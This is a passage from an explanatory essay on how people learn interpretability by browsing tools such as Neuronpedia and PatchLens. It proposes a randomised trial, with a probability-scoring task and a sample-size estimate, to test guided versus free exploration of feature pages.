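Vocabulary is the easiest thing to learn from an explorer. A visitor who opens twenty feature pages sees the words "layer", "activation" and "token" on each one. But exposure isn't enough for everyone. In the PatchLens study, 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned trouble with jargon or missing background knowledge.

Browsing can probably also give people a sense of what happens inside a model. In the same study, 47% of PatchLens users mentioned being able to see what the model was doing with their text, compared with 24% of Transformer Explainer users. Watching candidate words change from layer to layer may help people stop thinking that the model looks up whole replies.

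People can learn to form hypotheses too. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues gave 13 philosophy graduate students a programming notebook for the logit lens. One student wanted to know whether the model used gender stereotypes and gave it a series of pairs that ended with "actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, although the final answer began with "co", presumably for "copilot". This was an interesting lead, but the student didn't know how to draw firm conclusions about the model from it.

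That next step requires skills that browsing doesn't naturally teach. The student would need to test many occupations, build a comparison set without gendered pairs, and count how often "steward" appears anyway. Base rates are just as easy to overlook on a feature page, because visitors can read hundreds of activation densities without working out what they imply.

Visitors also won't learn how an SAE is trained, because the site displays the finished dictionary. A lesson on training needs at least a small example for students to work through by hand, such as the earlier one with two numbers.

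The PatchLens study shows that beginners can do causal testing, but they need to know why they are doing it. Several of the philosophy students asked for a way to intervene because they realized that the logit lens didn't show whether the model used what the lens displayed. Someone who only reads feature pages may never notice that a feature can fire without affecting the model's output.

### A trial of Neuronpedia

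A trial could measure all of this by randomly assigning adults with no training in AI to four groups and giving each person 45 minutes.

| Group | Activity |
|---|---|
| Free browsing | Explore Neuronpedia's feature pages and text box after a short tour |
| Guided testing | Use the same pages, but write a prediction before each test, check it and explain any surprise |
| Worked examples | Read how someone else tested the same features, with screenshots but no live tool |
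| No lesson | Do an unrelated task |

The three groups with a lesson would get the same one-page glossary, so that no one would fail a question because their lesson left out a word. The group without a lesson would show whether scores change just from taking the test twice.

The main task would be to predict when unfamiliar features fire. Before and after the session, participants would see the pages of eight new features without the text box. For each feature, they would read ten new sentences and give the probability that it fires on each sentence. The researchers would already have run the sentences through the model, so they would grade the predictions against the feature's actual activations rather than its label.

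The score for each sentence would be

(p − y)²

where p is the person's probability and y is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A person who says 90% scores 0.01 if the feature fires and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25. This rewards people for admitting doubt when a page is unclear.

The researchers should draw features at random from a dictionary, leaving out only those that almost never fire, and give different participants different sets. The sentences should include near misses. About half of the features should have labels that earlier testing found to be wrong or too broad, because guided learners who improved only on features with good labels would have learned to trust labels rather than question them.

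*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends a similar prediction task for testing whether explanations help people, along with tasks in which people find the causes of errors and propose fixes. Shorter questions in the trial could cover the skills that browsing seems least likely to teach:

- **Base rates.** A feature fires on 90% of recipes and 2% of other texts, and one text in 200 is a recipe. If it fires, how likely is the text to be a recipe? (About 18%.)
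- **Causal testing.** A feature is active on a prompt. Would reading more top texts, checking its promoted tokens or suppressing it best show whether the model uses it here?
- **Training.** If researchers trained the SAE again with a different random start, would every feature come back?

The trial would need about 120 people per group to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between guided testing and free browsing, and between guided testing and worked examples. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting each difference and a stricter significance threshold to allow for two comparisons. Both earlier trials paid $12 per person. At that rate, 480 participants would cost $5,760 before fees.

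The researchers should publish their rules for excluding participants in advance and report results for everyone they assigned to a group, because adding back six excluded participants halved the gap in the PatchLens study. They should also repeat the test two weeks later with features from another model, since neither earlier trial measured whether participants remembered what they learned or could apply it elsewhere.

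If guided testing worked better than free browsing but only as well as the worked examples, teachers could use a well-written handout and save the live site for students who want to go further. If free browsing worked no better than having no lesson, that would be a good reason to put a short guided exercise before Neuronpedia's feature pages.
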